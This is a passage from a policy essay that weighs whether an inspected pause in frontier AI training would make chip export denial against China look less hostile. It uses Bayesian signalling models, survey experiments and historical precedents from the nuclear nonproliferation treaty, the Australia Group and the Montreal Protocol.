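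The payoffs in this game also show how an excluded power could come to think better of a coalition and still behave as before. A benign player does better by cooperating only if the chance that its partner will cooperate, p, is above one-half. Cooperation earns p dollars on average, while defection earns two-thirds of p plus one-third of (1 − p). If the player's estimate of p rises from 20 to 25 percent, or from 5 to 30, the player still does better by defecting. Real politics would also have a threshold, though it would be somewhere else and might differ from one decision to another. If the excluded power came to see the coalition as slightly less hostile, most of the retaliation that matters to the coalition might not change.

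### The price of a convincing gesture

Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, doubts that states can often find Kydd's middle range, because a gesture large enough to persuade a rival usually leaves the state that makes it exposed. He argues that states can reveal benign motives without endangering themselves only when others can tell offensive capabilities from defensive ones and neither kind has the advantage. His cases are the Anglo-German naval race, Khrushchev's troop cuts and Gorbachev's arms control.

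Frontier AI seems to fail the first of these conditions. A model that is good at finding flaws in software can help to repair a power grid's computers or to attack them. A government can show that it is building forts and not bombers, but a laboratory can't easily show that its next model will be useful only for defence. Stopping training altogether is at least easy to interpret, but it deprives the members of the defensive uses of the models they would have trained, which they would regret if a rival caught up.

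Chip denial limits that danger for the coalition, which makes the pause easier to offer but weaker as evidence of motive. Jervis argued that states that can survive being cheated can wait to see what others do, which usually makes cooperation easier. But he also saw that a state that is safe because it is much more powerful than the others can exploit them, and that they have little leverage to make it behave well. To Beijing, a coalition with most of the world's AI chips would look like such a state.

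### A coalition can fear AI and want to stay ahead

Two types of government are too few, because a government can sincerely hold both motives at once, as the mixed American record on chips suggests. Such a government would pause because it feared the technology, and keep denying chips because it wanted to be first when training resumed.

Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the coalition cares only about safety, a 50 percent chance that it cares only about dominance, and a 30 percent chance that it cares about both. Suppose also that a coalition that cares about safety, alone or along with dominance, has an 80 percent chance of pausing, while one that cares only about dominance has a 10 percent chance. After a pause, Beijing's three estimates become about 36, 11 and 53 percent. It should now be 89 percent confident that the coalition cares about safety, up from 50 percent.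 But it should still see a 64 percent chance that the coalition cares about dominance, down from 80 percent.

These numbers are invented too, but the pattern depends little on them. A pause is strong evidence about how the members see the technology, but weaker evidence about how they see the excluded power, which is what the hostile reading is about. To tell a coalition that is only afraid of the technology from one that is afraid and also wants to lead, Beijing would need to see the members give up rank and not just speed. Selling chips for supervised civilian use or giving a newcomer a veto might qualify. A longer pause would not, because a coalition that wants to lead would be as willing to extend it as one that is only afraid.

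### How people read conciliatory signals

The calculations so far assume an observer who weighs evidence correctly. Experiments suggest that people don't, and that the errors mostly work against reassurance.

*The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2019) reports two survey experiments on members of the American public about the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, in which a rival accepted inspected limits on its programme. The respondents most likely to revise their beliefs were those who needed reassurance least, so a costly signal meant to reassure the suspicious drove opinions further apart. If officials in Beijing react in the same way, a pause would impress those who already favoured working with Washington and leave the others' views unchanged. It might still matter by giving the first group evidence to use in internal debates.

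People also weigh bad news more heavily than good. In *Quick on the Draw*, a survey experiment on how Americans interpret other states' signals, respondents saw the mobilisation of a small part of an army as a credible sign of aggression, but did not see the withdrawal of even a large part as conciliatory. This is a problem for combining denial with a pause, because the excluded power would face a hostile act and a conciliatory one at the same time. Under Bayes' rule it should consider the two together, but an observer with this bias would mostly notice the denial.

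Both experiments measured American opinion. The closest evidence for China comes from a pair of parallel survey experiments that Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek published in 2024. The researchers found the thinking behind the security dilemma among the Chinese public as well as the American public. They also tested a popular remedy, asking people to consider the other side's perspective, and found that it could backfire when respondents saw the other side as a threat to their country's identity or goals. So urging people in Beijing to imagine how a frightened American official feels may not help much.

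Another experiment, conducted during the US–China trade war and summarised on the University of Hong Kong's *Faculty members* page, looked for ways to describe a retreat that let the public feel its own side had won. Such descriptions made it easier for the Chinese government to de-escalate. But when the American side used them too, they could undermine Beijing's effort to calm things down, even if the United States was backing down. A government in the chip-denial coalition would be tempted to describe its own pause this way. The easiest way to win American voters' support for a pause is to tell them that the United States is so far ahead that it can safely pause, but anybody in Beijing who wanted to respond with restraint would then have to explain why China was yielding to a victor.

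In *War or Peace?* (2017), students from three countries played a two-player game in which either player could strike first. The 106 Chinese and 99 Japanese participants attacked each other and the 115 Americans more often than they attacked compatriots. The attacks were mainly defensive, which fits Jervis's account of states that fight out of fear. However, the game included no conciliatory gesture for players to interpret.

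It is uncertain how far any of this applies to the people who would decide. Abbe (2026), a monograph on American and Chinese patterns of judgement, finds similarities as well as differences between the two countries and warns American officials against assuming that the other side thinks as they do. Leaders also seldom decide alone. In an experiment by Kertzer and other co-authors on judging an adversary's resolve, groups started with higher estimates than individuals and revised them less when given new information. The experiment tested judgements of resolve rather than goodwill, but if small groups are generally slow to revise a first impression, a pause after years of chip denial would come when the rival's leaders had already formed a view they would be slow to change.

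Leaders may not pay attention to the signal the coalition intends to send. Keren Yarhi-Milo's *Knowing the Adversary* (2014) compares how leaders and intelligence services judge a rival's intentions. Leaders give great weight to vivid information, such as their impressions from private meetings, while intelligence services concentrate on military capabilities. Yoder and Haynes cite the book as part of the evidence that decision makers are often far from rational in forming beliefs. A training pause might persuade neither group. A Chinese leader could learn more, or think he had, from meeting the American president than from any inspector's report, and his intelligence services would be counting the coalition's chips, which a pause does not reduce.

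### When intentions can change

Even if Beijing believes the signal, its relief might not last. However committed leaders are to the existing order, Jervis writes, "they cannot bind themselves and their successors to the same path." Chinese officials who have watched American chip policy since 2022 already know this.

Offensive realists, who are among the strict realists described earlier, would say Beijing should assume the worst whether or not the denying states pause. Yoder and Haynes reject this as a rule for rational actors. They argue that a rational state can't ignore informative evidence, and that a state that treats every rival as certainly hostile will fight needless contests with benign ones. But they think offensive realism may describe how people actually behave, and the low rates of cooperation in their laboratory experiments offer some support for that.

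A moderate version of the objection assumes that each year a safety-seeking coalition has a 20 percent chance of permanently switching to seeking dominance. If a pause has raised Beijing's belief that the coalition seeks safety to 67 percent, that belief then falls to 43 percent after two years and 34 percent after three. Without the pause, it would have fallen from 20 percent to 10 over the same three years. The pause still leaves Beijing less suspicious than it would have been, but the gap shrinks from 47 percentage points to 24. The objection therefore limits how much a pause reassures Beijing and for how long, but does not show that a pause is worthless.

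A coalition could slow this decay by renewing the pause at intervals, since each renewal is a new decision to forgo training, and a new government that renewed it would show something about its own motives. The inspectors would also help. Even if Beijing expected some future president to restart training, it could expect to find out in time to react, so it would not need to prepare for the worst in advance.

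How much warning Beijing would have when the pause ended depends on the denying states' hardware. A training run that takes four months on 25,000 H200 chips would take about a month on 100,000 well-connected ones. If those states kept accumulating chips during the pause, each year of it would shorten the warning.

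## Unequal rules and the nuclear nonproliferation treaty

A government can believe that its rival means well and still refuse to follow rules from which the rival has exempted itself. Diplomats have argued about such rules for almost sixty years, because the nuclear nonproliferation treaty allows five countries to have nuclear weapons. Their arguments bear directly on the fourth premise, that a common rule removes the charge of discrimination. One nuclear power tried to answer that charge by inviting inspectors into its own plants.

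### What makes a rule discriminatory

Governments use the word "discriminatory" for several different complaints. In the plainest case, the rules themselves are unequal, as the nuclear treaty's openly are.

Enforcement can also be unequal, with one state punished for conduct that is tolerated in another. Tannenwald reports in *Justice and Fairness in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* that many non-nuclear states think Iran, which belongs to the treaty, is treated more harshly than India and Israel, which built nuclear weapons outside it.

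A rule that binds every state and is enforced equally can still burden some states far more than others. A ban on new uranium enrichment plants would apply to every country, but countries that already had plants would lose little.

An inspected coalition pause addresses the unequal rules on training but not those on chips. During the pause, the excluded power is formally freer than the members to train frontier models, because it has signed nothing. Inspection helps somewhat with unequal enforcement, because a coalition that lets inspectors watch its own laboratories is harder to accuse of excusing its friends. That accusation would soon return if the members forgave one of their own for a secret training run but sabotaged an outsider's data centre for the same offence. A pause can't remove the unequal effects and may increase them, because the members enter it with better models.

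### The bargain of 1968

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in July 1968 and came into force in 1970. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. The treaty therefore favours China through the same kind of unequal rule that chip denial applies against it.

Every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, Article IV affirms an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear technology and promises help in obtaining it, while Article VI commits the nuclear states to pursue disarmament in good faith. When the American and Soviet governments presented a draft in August 1967, President Lyndon Johnson played down the inequality. In *Statement by the President on the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee's Draft Treaty* (1967), he said the issue was no longer whether some countries had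 the weapons and others did not, but whether nations would stop a bad situation from getting worse. The National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008) records that Brazil saw the treaty as an affront to its sovereignty and that Australia's prime minister wanted to keep a nuclear option.

Article VI is a single sentence, and people still disagree about how much it requires. The House Armed Services Committee's *Nonproliferation and Disarmament* (2013) records a hearing in which Stephen Rademaker, a former State Department official, argued that it requires only honest negotiation and that many agreements with Moscow had satisfied it. He cited a 1969 White House memo to Henry Kissinger that described the article as essentially hortatory and said it "presents no problems". Thomas Graham, a former arms control ambassador, told the same hearing that other countries had not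 given up nuclear weapons as a gift. He said they expected something in return for accepting a permanently second-class military position, and that the bargain was still largely unachieved more than forty years later.

Tannenwald argues that states will tolerate unequal rules if the inequality rests on some principle. For the nonproliferation treaty, the principle was that disarmament would eventually end the inequality. She thinks the treaty lost legitimacy as non-nuclear states came to see it as a way to manage the existing distribution of weapons rather than a plan to change it. The treaty originally ran for 25 years, but in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely, with no sign of disarmament.

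A coalition pause would reverse this arrangement. The NPT's inequality was supposed to last only until the nuclear states disarmed permanently, whereas the coalition's members would restrain themselves temporarily and deny chips with no stated end. If Tannenwald is right about what makes inequality bearable, announcing a date or a condition for ending chip denial might do as much for the policy's legitimacy as pausing training.

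A coalition that paused its own training but kept refusing chips would offer the excluded power something like the NPT's Article VI, which commits members to pursue negotiations on disarmament, but nothing like Article IV, which supports access to peaceful nuclear technology. And nearly all the countries that complain about the NPT chose to join it, whereas nobody would have asked China to agree to the coalition's rules.

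### The charge of nuclear apartheid

India never joined the treaty, and in May 1998 it tested five nuclear devices. Singh (1998), a senior adviser to the prime minister, defended the tests in *Against Nuclear Apartheid*. He asked why nuclear weapons would be dangerous in India's hands if they made five other countries safer. He used "apartheid" to mean that most of the world either had nuclear weapons or was protected by another country's, while Africa and southern Asia had no such protection. The protected area stretched from Vancouver to Vladivostok and included Japan, South Korea and Australasia.

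Singh offered two remedies, universal disarmament or equal security for everyone. Partial restraint by the five nuclear powers did not satisfy him. They had conducted more than 2,000 nuclear tests before the test ban, and he dismissed the ban as a way to ratify the status quo. He could also show that India accepted bans that applied to everyone, since it was an original party to the conventions on chemical and biological weapons.

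Security probably mattered more than discrimination in India's decision to test. Singh insisted that security was the motive, and he cited China's attack in 1962, its first bomb in 1964 and its nuclear help to Pakistan. But he also connected security to discrimination. He argued that India could have kept its nuclear option in reserve as long as nobody had formally legitimised the weapons, and that the treaty's extension in 1995 ended that possibility. If he was right, an unequal rule helped turn a security worry into a weapons programme. However, he was an official defending a decision already taken, so he had good reason to make it look forced.

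Some conservative critics consider the complaint a cynical excuse. A Hudson Institute essay observes that people argue about nuclear weapons in moral terms far more than they did about other technologies that only some countries had. Tannenwald answers that countries that don't want a bomb make the same complaint. South Korea, a close American ally, was indignant when Washington would not let it enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, although Japan could do both. A leading Seoul newspaper called the American negotiator the "non-proliferation Taliban".

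South Korea's complaint is closer than India's to what Chinese officials say about chips, because it concerned a technology with large civilian uses. Cuts in the American arsenal would not have resolved it. Tannenwald distinguishes procedural grievances, such as the lack of a body to enforce disarmament, from distributive ones about who gets security and technology. A pause under inspection would mainly address procedural grievances, not the distributive grievance caused by a shortage of chips.

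India's grievance eased when it gained access to civil nuclear trade. President George W. Bush agreed to the trade if India separated its civil plants from its military ones and put the civil ones under inspection. India kept its weapons and could build more, and the United States gave up none of its own. According to Tannenwald, Indian leaders felt that the deal had put right an old injustice. But it also created a new grievance for Pakistan, which asked for the same exception and, in its irritation, blocked talks on a treaty to stop the production of fissile material. This is one case, and trade and strategy drove it more than fairness did, but it suggests that an excluded power may value access and recognition more than any restraint by the suppliers.

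### Johnson's offer to admit inspectors

The closest precedent in the NPT's history for a state binding itself under inspection dates from before anyone had signed the treaty. Safeguards are the inspections and accounting checks that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses to confirm that civil nuclear material isn't going into weapons. The planned treaty would make safeguards compulsory for non-nuclear states but not for nuclear states.

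The countries that would be inspected worried about their industries. Arms Control Wonk's *LBJ's Safeguards Legacy* (2013) explains that their plants would be open to intrusive surveillance, while those of the nuclear states would not. Inspections also cost money and can expose commercial secrets. An industrial country such as West Germany or Japan could object on these grounds without wanting a bomb, and a treaty without those two would have lost much of its purpose. War on the Rocks notes that one of the treaty's attractions for Moscow was that it would bar German and Japanese nuclear weapons.

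Johnson answered the complaint in early December 1967 by offering to open all US nuclear activities to the agency once the treaty's safeguards applied, "excluding only those with direct national security significance". The offer covered private and government plants, including more than 80 reactors, according to a 4 December press report in Papers Past, a New Zealand newspaper archive.

The exclusion covered everything that made the United States a nuclear power. Johnson offered to share the burden of inspection, but the right to possess weapons remained as unequal as before. In an interview recorded for the LBJ Presidential Library (1968), an official who had taken part in the talks recalled that Washington had considered a more even-handed idea earlier, in April 1964. The United States would have put its own fissile material under safeguards if other countries did the same.

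After 1970 all five nuclear states signed voluntary-offer agreements, which allow the IAEA to inspect some of their plants but do not oblige it to. The American and British texts roughly match Johnson's promise, while the French, Russian and Chinese ones are narrower. The IAEA has inspected very little under these agreements. The NRC, which regulates civil nuclear plants in the United States, lists more than 250 facilities as eligible. Between 1980 and 2005 the IAEA selected and inspected 13 of them: six power reactors, five fuel factories and two projects for diluting weapons-grade uranium. In its report for 2024, the IAEA drew conclusions only about "selected facilities" in the five nuclear states.

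The main reason is that such inspections achieve little for their cost. Inspectors who clear a reactor in Ohio learn nothing about American weapons, which the treaty permits anyway. Arms Control Wonk reports that in the 1990s the agency estimated that covering all civil nuclear activity in the five states would cost more than twice its annual safeguards budget. A separate American estimate from 1996 added India, Pakistan and Israel and covered all nuclear material, at about 875 sites. That would have taken 35,000 days of inspectors' work a year, compared with the 8,200 the agency was then using. For years, the agency's policy was to add inspections in nuclear states only for a specific benefit or if somebody else paid.

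Inspections would be more useful in a coalition pause, because the members would have promised not to do what the inspectors were looking for, so each visit could reveal a breach. The national security exclusion is harder to apply to AI. Military reactors and power stations serve different purposes, but a military data centre can train the same model as a commercial one. If the members exempted their defence ministries' computers, as Johnson exempted weapons plants, the inspectors could not confirm that frontier training had stopped.

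The timing suggests that Johnson's offer may have helped win signatures. In January 1968 the two superpowers presented a complete draft with an agreed article on safeguards, and Johnson (1968), in *Statement by the President on the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*, said the revisions would make it "widely acceptable". The treaty opened for signature less than six months later. But other concessions came in the same period. The State Department's history of the negotiations shows the American side insisting that Euratom, the European nuclear community that included West Germany, be able to keep its own safeguards. We therefore can't separate the effect of Johnson's offer from that of changes to the text by looking at the order of events. The five later agreements all state the aim of encouraging universal acceptance of safeguards, but this is evidence only of what the nuclear states hoped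 for.

India's decision is more informative. It objected to the unequal right to weapons and refused to sign in 1968, even though Johnson had already made his offer. The offer therefore most likely removed an obstacle for countries that had other reasons to join. Even that effect was limited, since in 2013 some governments were still asking the agency's board for more inspections in the nuclear states, on grounds of fairness. Arms Control Wonk doubted that granting the request would gain much support, because most non-nuclear states cared far more about disarmament.

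### Do others follow when the nuclear states hold back?

American officials have often claimed that cutting the US arsenal helps stop the spread of nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation* (Knopf, 2012) collects the arguments for and against this claim and groups them under security, institutions, norms, domestic politics and psychology.

There are reasons both for and against expecting restraint by the nuclear states to influence other countries. A country that fears only a non-nuclear neighbour has little reason to care about American or Chinese warheads, but India fears China, which is one of the five nuclear states the NPT recognises. The treaty is also an exchange, so a country that thinks the other side has broken its commitments may not keep its own. Large arsenals may teach governments that a great power needs nuclear weapons, just as poor countries keep national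 airlines because modern states have them. Restraint by a rival could help domestic politicians who favour restraint, or make them look naive. Finally, people who feel cheated sometimes refuse to cooperate even when cooperation would benefit them.

In *Bolstering Nonproliferation through Disarmament Progress*, a Belfer Center summary of his own article, Knopf judges the reaction to unfair treatment, which combines norms with psychology, to be the most potent of these. Some critics expect restraint to backfire, because allies who doubt American protection may want weapons of their own. Knopf answers that neither side's arguments hold everywhere, so some connection between disarmament and nonproliferation probably exists and varies from case to case. He expects its effect to be modest. The inference is fair, but a connection that exists in some cases could still be too weak to matter to policy.

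Kroenig (2016), in *US nuclear weapons and non-proliferation*, compared the size of the American arsenal between 1945 and 2011 with how other states behaved, controlling for security, economic and political influences. An earlier draft, in the record of the 2012 House hearing, gives more detail on the method. To study the spread of weapons in that draft, Kroenig recorded whether each non-nuclear country was exploring, pursuing or acquiring nuclear weapons in each year from 1945 to 2000. He also examined whether states gave others sensitive nuclear help and how they voted on nonproliferation in the United Nations Security Council.

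He found no relationship between the size of the American arsenal and any of these outcomes. The result held when he used yearly changes in the arsenal instead of its size, when he combined the arsenals of all five nuclear powers, and when he looked at allies, non-allies and different periods separately. The one exception in the draft was that countries outside America's alliances were somewhat less likely to explore nuclear weapons when the arsenal was larger, although they were no less likely to pursue or acquire them.

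The finding deserves weight because advocates of the link had offered mostly assertion. Gartzke and Kroenig (2014) likewise found little systematic evidence that nuclear postures affect the spread of weapons. Yet the draft's design makes such an effect hard to detect. Every country faces the same American arsenal each year, so however many countries the draft covers, its data from 1945 to 2000 contain only 56 yearly readings of that arsenal. Those readings rose and fell with the Cold War, as did much else, so the arsenal's effect is hard to isolate. Security Council votes are also a crude measure of support, since governments bargain beforehand and often drop resolutions they expect to fail.

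Knopf had already raised another difficulty that in effect answers the published article. He argued that non-nuclear states judge the five nuclear-weapon states mainly by decisions that show whether a government means to keep nuclear weapons for ever, such as whether it ratifies the test ban, rather than by the number of warheads. A country that cuts its stockpile from 10,000 warheads to 5,000 and modernises the rest shows them that it means to keep its weapons. Kroenig, who takes the opposite side, makes nearly the same point when he says it is hard to imagine Iran's leaders giving up their programme because Washington deployed 1,000 strategic warheads instead of 1,550.

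By this argument, a pause should count for more than an arms cut because it stops an activity altogether. But the members would keep and use the models they had already trained, like a nuclear state that stopped building warheads but kept its stockpile. Singh would have seen such a warhead freeze as another way to ratify the status quo.

### Support for the rules

Knopf separates a direct link, in which the nuclear states' conduct leads a country to seek nuclear weapons, from an indirect one, in which their conduct makes other countries less willing to enforce the rules. The indirect link is closer to the question about chips. A coalition pause might change how far China, and the countries that trade with both sides, tolerate the restrictions or work around them, though no one expects it to persuade China to stop wanting advanced AI.

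Tannenwald thinks the evidence for this indirect link is strong. Countries that support the NPT have resisted tougher inspections, stricter rules on leaving the treaty and international control of nuclear fuel, objecting that the new burdens would fall on them. At one preparatory meeting, a Brazilian delegate urged members to avoid anything that further widened the gap between the rights and duties of nuclear and non-nuclear states. Tannenwald acknowledges that security and commercial interests also contribute to the resistance. In 2009 a bipartisan American commission on nuclear strategy, quoted by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, warned that some countries might not support nonproliferation efforts if the nuclear states took no further agreed steps.

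President Obama's speech in Prague in April 2009 offers a harder test of whether such countries do more when the nuclear states restrain themselves. He committed the United States to seek a world without nuclear weapons, and the speech was popular abroad. But a year later, the Carnegie Endowment (2010) found that the leaders of Brazil, South Africa, Indonesia and Malaysia had not accepted his argument that steps towards disarmament called for matching steps on nonproliferation. Rademaker told Congress in 2012 that he saw no sign of the promised cooperation and could point to cases where cooperation had declined. Sanctions on Iran and North Korea did become tougher, but New Paradigms Forum's *The Incoherence of "Disarmament versus Nonproliferation"* attributes this to those countries' secret plants, missile launches and nuclear tests.

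The treaty's 2010 review conference went better, and every member accepted its final document. Tannenwald gives Obama some credit for the improved mood, but she thinks the conference would probably have failed without a deal on the Middle East, because Arab states had long objected to Israel's nuclear weapons. Progress on their specific grievance seems to have mattered more than a general show of restraint. The promised conference on the Middle East was then not held on time, and an Egyptian delegation walked out of the next round of treaty talks in protest.

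The evidence that unequal rules make countries reluctant to help is stronger than the evidence that partial restraint restores their cooperation. Perhaps the complaint about disarmament was always partly a bargaining position, or perhaps the restraint was too slight to matter, since Obama's modest treaty with Russia came with a large programme to modernise the American arsenal. As late as 2024, the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA) recorded growing frustration among non-nuclear states at the lack of progress. A full halt to frontier training would be a bigger concession than any of the five nuclear states has made with its weapons, so the nuclear record is a poor guide to how other countries would respond.

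Their own interests would limit how far countries in the middle responded to a pause. Kroenig's draft describes South Korea's dilemma in 2012, when Washington wanted it to join an embargo on Iranian oil that threatened 9.4 percent of its supply. He thought Seoul was unlikely to have considered the size of the American arsenal in its decision. A government whose data centres earn money from Chinese customers would face a similar choice about chip denial, since joining would mean losing business that a pause in California would not replace.

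## Export denial by states that have given up the thing themselves

The five nuclear powers asked other countries to forgo nuclear weapons while keeping their own. The states that restrict trade in the ingredients of chemical and biological weapons have been in a better position to ask, because they have renounced those weapons. So were the states that stopped trading ozone-destroying chemicals with countries outside their treaty, because they were phasing out the chemicals at home. If giving something up makes denying it to others look less hostile, the effect should appear in these cases.

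### Suppliers without the weapons

In early 1984 United Nations investigators found that Iraq had used chemical weapons in its war with Iran and had bought some of the ingredients through legitimate trade. According to the Australia Group's *History*, several countries then introduced export controls, but these differed and buyers began looking for ways around them. Australia invited these countries to align their licensing. *The Australia Group at 40* (Brockmann, 2025) reports that the group began work in 1985 with 15 states and now has 42, plus the European Union. Neither Russia nor China is a member.

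The group is informal and has no treaty. Its members agree by consensus on five lists, which cover chemical ingredients, dangerous germs and toxins, and the equipment for making or handling them. Each government decides whether to license a sale, and members promise not to undercut one another's refusals. These controls are milder than chip denial because a member can sell a listed item to almost any buyer it trusts.

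The members have also all joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which ban the weapons outright for everyone. The chemical convention has inspectors who check that members destroy their stockpiles and who visit civilian chemical plants. The biological convention has no inspectors, so it could not settle Soviet doubts about whether the United States had really ended its programme.

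The group's position is close to that of a coalition that paused frontier training but refused to sell chips. Its members gave up the weapons but kept their chemical and pharmaceutical industries, just as the coalition would keep its chips. They renounced the weapons permanently, which goes further than a pause, yet other countries have objected to their export controls for more than thirty years.

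### A complaint from inside the convention

Iran suffered the attacks that led to the group's creation, and it became one of the group's harshest critics. When it ratified the chemical convention in 1997, it declared that "exclusive and non-transparent regimes" hindering peaceful trade in chemicals should be disbanded. In the same declaration, reproduced in Iran Watch's *Iran's Statement Upon Ratifying the Chemical Weapons Convention (Excerpts)* (1997), Iran reserved the right to withdraw if it faced restrictions incompatible with the convention. Twenty-five years later, Najafi (2022), in *Statement by H.E. Dr. Reza Najafi*, was still condemning "arbitrary export control exclusive clubs". Najafi, a deputy foreign minister, also accused German, other European and American companies of complicity in Iraq's crimes for supplying its weapons programme. It could easily seem to Iran that suppliers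 who had been careless with Iraq were being strict with the country Iraq had attacked.

The legal argument is about Article XI of the chemical convention and Article X of the biological one, in which members undertake to allow the fullest possible exchange of materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes. Brockmann reports that non-aligned states, mostly developing countries outside the main military alliances, thought Article XI would prohibit barriers to trade in chemicals. The Australia Group (1994) replied that Article I forbids members from ever helping anyone make chemical weapons, so a government that licensed exports carelessly would violate it.

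SIPRI (2024), a briefing from the Stockholm peace research institute, partly supports the suppliers. It points out that the treaties recognise a right to take part in exchanges but attach conditions to technology transfers and oblige nobody to make them. But a lawful refusal can still seem unfair. The group promises in its guidelines not to impede trade that "could not contribute" to weapons, which is narrow, since items are on the lists because they could contribute.

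The Australia Group's members once seemed to accept that inspection should change how they treated other countries. In August 1992, as negotiators were finishing the Chemical Weapons Convention, the members pledged to review their export restrictions with the aim of removing them for states that fully complied with it. *The Australia Group and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, an editorial from September 1993, described the group as a stop-gap and argued that if the convention created enough confidence, governments would need only to monitor trade without inhibiting it. It also warned that even fully compliant states would see the group as discriminatory. The group's 25 members then included no African countries and only one country each from Asia, Eastern Europe and Latin America.

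According to IDSA (2011), an article from an Indian defence institute, it was assumed that the group would cease to exist once the convention was operating. Instead it kept its lists and admitted more members, on the grounds that some countries were still running weapons programmes. A state could accept the ban, open its factories to inspectors and still need a licence under rules written by a group it did not belong to.

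The members had accepted the same ban as everybody else, but they alone decided which fellow parties to trust with the ingredients. That explains much of why accepting the ban did not end the complaint.

Iran's own proposals support this explanation. Three years after the chemical convention took effect, its members had to stop trading one class of chemicals with states outside it, and for another class they must obtain a certificate of how the buyer will use them. Iran has urged members to consider extending the ban to all the chemicals on the convention's schedules. On the biological side, Iran wants members to withhold germs, equipment and technology from countries that have not joined. So Iran accepts denial when a treaty's members apply it to outsiders. Iran has an obvious interest in this, because the main target is Israel. But the distinction is reasonable, because a country can escape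 a treaty's restrictions by joining the treaty, and joining does not entitle it to escape the Australia Group's.

If China joined a coalition's pause and the United States, the Netherlands and Japan still restricted its access to chips, it would have the same grievance as Iran, over a far more valuable good.

### How India came round

In 1992 a delegation from a developing country told the United Nations' disarmament conference in Geneva that closed-door "clubs", "groups" and "regimes" could not prevent proliferation through discriminatory limits on trade. The report of the Conference on Disarmament (1992) doesn't name the country, but it was almost certainly India, because the delegation recalled a disarmament plan its government had presented in 1988. The delegation was speaking mainly about nuclear weapons, but its objection applied to suppliers' clubs in general.

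India nevertheless joined the chemical convention at the start and declared a stockpile. By October 2002 it and the United States had met the target of destroying a fifth of their stocks within five years, according to the Acronym Institute's *Compilation of Statements*. India disarmed under this treaty, which exempted no country, after refusing a nuclear treaty that exempted five. This is some of the best evidence that states that reject an unequal rule will accept a common one. It isn't conclusive, because India surely valued chemical weapons much less than nuclear ones.

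India later moved towards the suppliers' club as well. It built its own system of export controls, and IDSA notes that chemicals were the largest category of its dual-use exports (goods with both civilian and military uses). President Obama and then France backed its candidacy, a team from the group visited in April 2011, and India became a member in 2018. To win India over, the existing members offered it a seat and accepted no new limits on themselves. India was also growing closer to the United States for other reasons, so the offer of a seat doesn't fully explain the shift.

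The group admits few new members. An applicant must belong to both conventions, enforce effective controls, and make, export or transship listed goods, and every existing member must agree to admit it. Only Mexico and India have joined since 2007. Since 2014 other countries have been able to declare that they follow the group's rules without getting a vote on them, but only Kazakhstan has done so. Brockmann suggests that others may see this as second-class membership. China could see late entry to a coalition the same way.

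The complaint eased after April 2004, when the UN Security Council required every state to maintain export controls on materials for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Many governments then set up control systems, most of them using some version of the Australia Group's lists. The group still wrote the lists, but the duty to have controls now came from the United Nations. It also helped that the attacks of September 2001 had made terrorism a common worry, and that the European Union and the United States ran programmes to help other countries build their systems. Still, many states that had no part in writing the rules were willing to apply them once a wider body had made export control a general duty.

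The members' commitment to give up their own chemical weapons may still have helped. Iran never carried out its threat to leave the convention, and nobody can know what it would have said about suppliers that had kept their chemical weapons. When the United States finished destroying its stockpile in 2023, Iran (2023) welcomed the news but added that it should have happened 16 years earlier. A halt to frontier training would take effect much faster than the destruction of a chemical stockpile, so its members would not have to ask outsiders to wait decades.

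### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 comes closer than the Australia Group to combining denial with an open offer of membership. It limited the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, mainly the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, aerosols and foams. Industrial countries agreed to halve their CFC consumption by the end of the 1990s. Developing countries that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year could delay their cuts by ten years.

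Article 4 of the protocol restricted trade with non-members. From 1990, members stopped importing the controlled chemicals from them, and restrictions on exports to them and on imported products containing the chemicals were to follow. A country could avoid these restrictions without joining if it met the protocol's limits and supplied data to prove it.

China and India stayed out of the Montreal Protocol at first. They had contributed little to ozone depletion and were expecting hundreds of millions of households to buy their first refrigerator. The substitutes for CFCs cost more, and Western companies controlled much of the technology for making them. Both governments wanted money and access to that technology before they would join.

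In London in June 1990, the members of the Montreal Protocol agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000 in industrial countries and by 2010 in developing ones. They also set up a fund to cover developing countries' extra costs, with $160 million for its first three years, rising to $240 million if China and India joined. Developing countries got half the seats on the committee that ran the fund, and the members acknowledged in the amended treaty that these countries' ability to comply would depend on finance and technology. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

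The order of events suggests that the money mattered a great deal. The industrial countries accepted limits on themselves in 1987, in a treaty that also restricted trade with non-members, but China and India stayed out until the members agreed to pay, and joined soon afterwards. The extra $80 million was a small sum for two countries with about two billion people between them, so they may have been counting on later payments. The trade restrictions probably also made the offer harder to refuse, because a country outside the treaty would have had more trouble each year buying CFCs or selling refrigerators abroad. Threats like these have most of their effect before anyone carries them out, which makes that effect hard to measure.

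Self-restraint did less to persuade China and India directly, but the bargain could hardly have worked without it. India would hardly have accepted money to give up CFCs while American and European factories went on producing them. The meeting that created the fund also tightened the restraint from a 50% cut to a complete phase-out, so the effects of the fund and the restraint cannot be fully separated. The phase-out in the richest markets also gave companies a reason to develop substitutes that everyone could use, whereas a training pause would not give the excluded power a substitute for chips.

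The Chinese and Indian position also shows that an outsider can accept restraint as sincere without being grateful for it. If the industrial countries had caused the damage, stopping was the least they owed everyone else. Beijing could make a similar argument about a coalition whose companies had led the race to build more powerful AI.

The main concession to poorer countries would be much harder to copy for AI. During the ten-year delay, developing countries could increase their use of CFCs while industrial countries cut theirs. Industrial countries could accept this because more refrigerators in Indian homes didn't threaten anyone's security. An equivalent delay for AI would let China keep training larger models for some years after the members had stopped, which could easily use up the 12-month lead the members have in the earlier illustration.

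### China's campaign on peaceful uses

China has raised the question of peaceful trade in chemicals since the Chemical Weapons Convention was being negotiated. In February 1992, Hu, speaking for China in Geneva, listed Article XI, which covers such trade, among the major unresolved issues (*Final Record of the 614th Plenary Meeting*). Three decades later, China began campaigning on the issue at the UN General Assembly.

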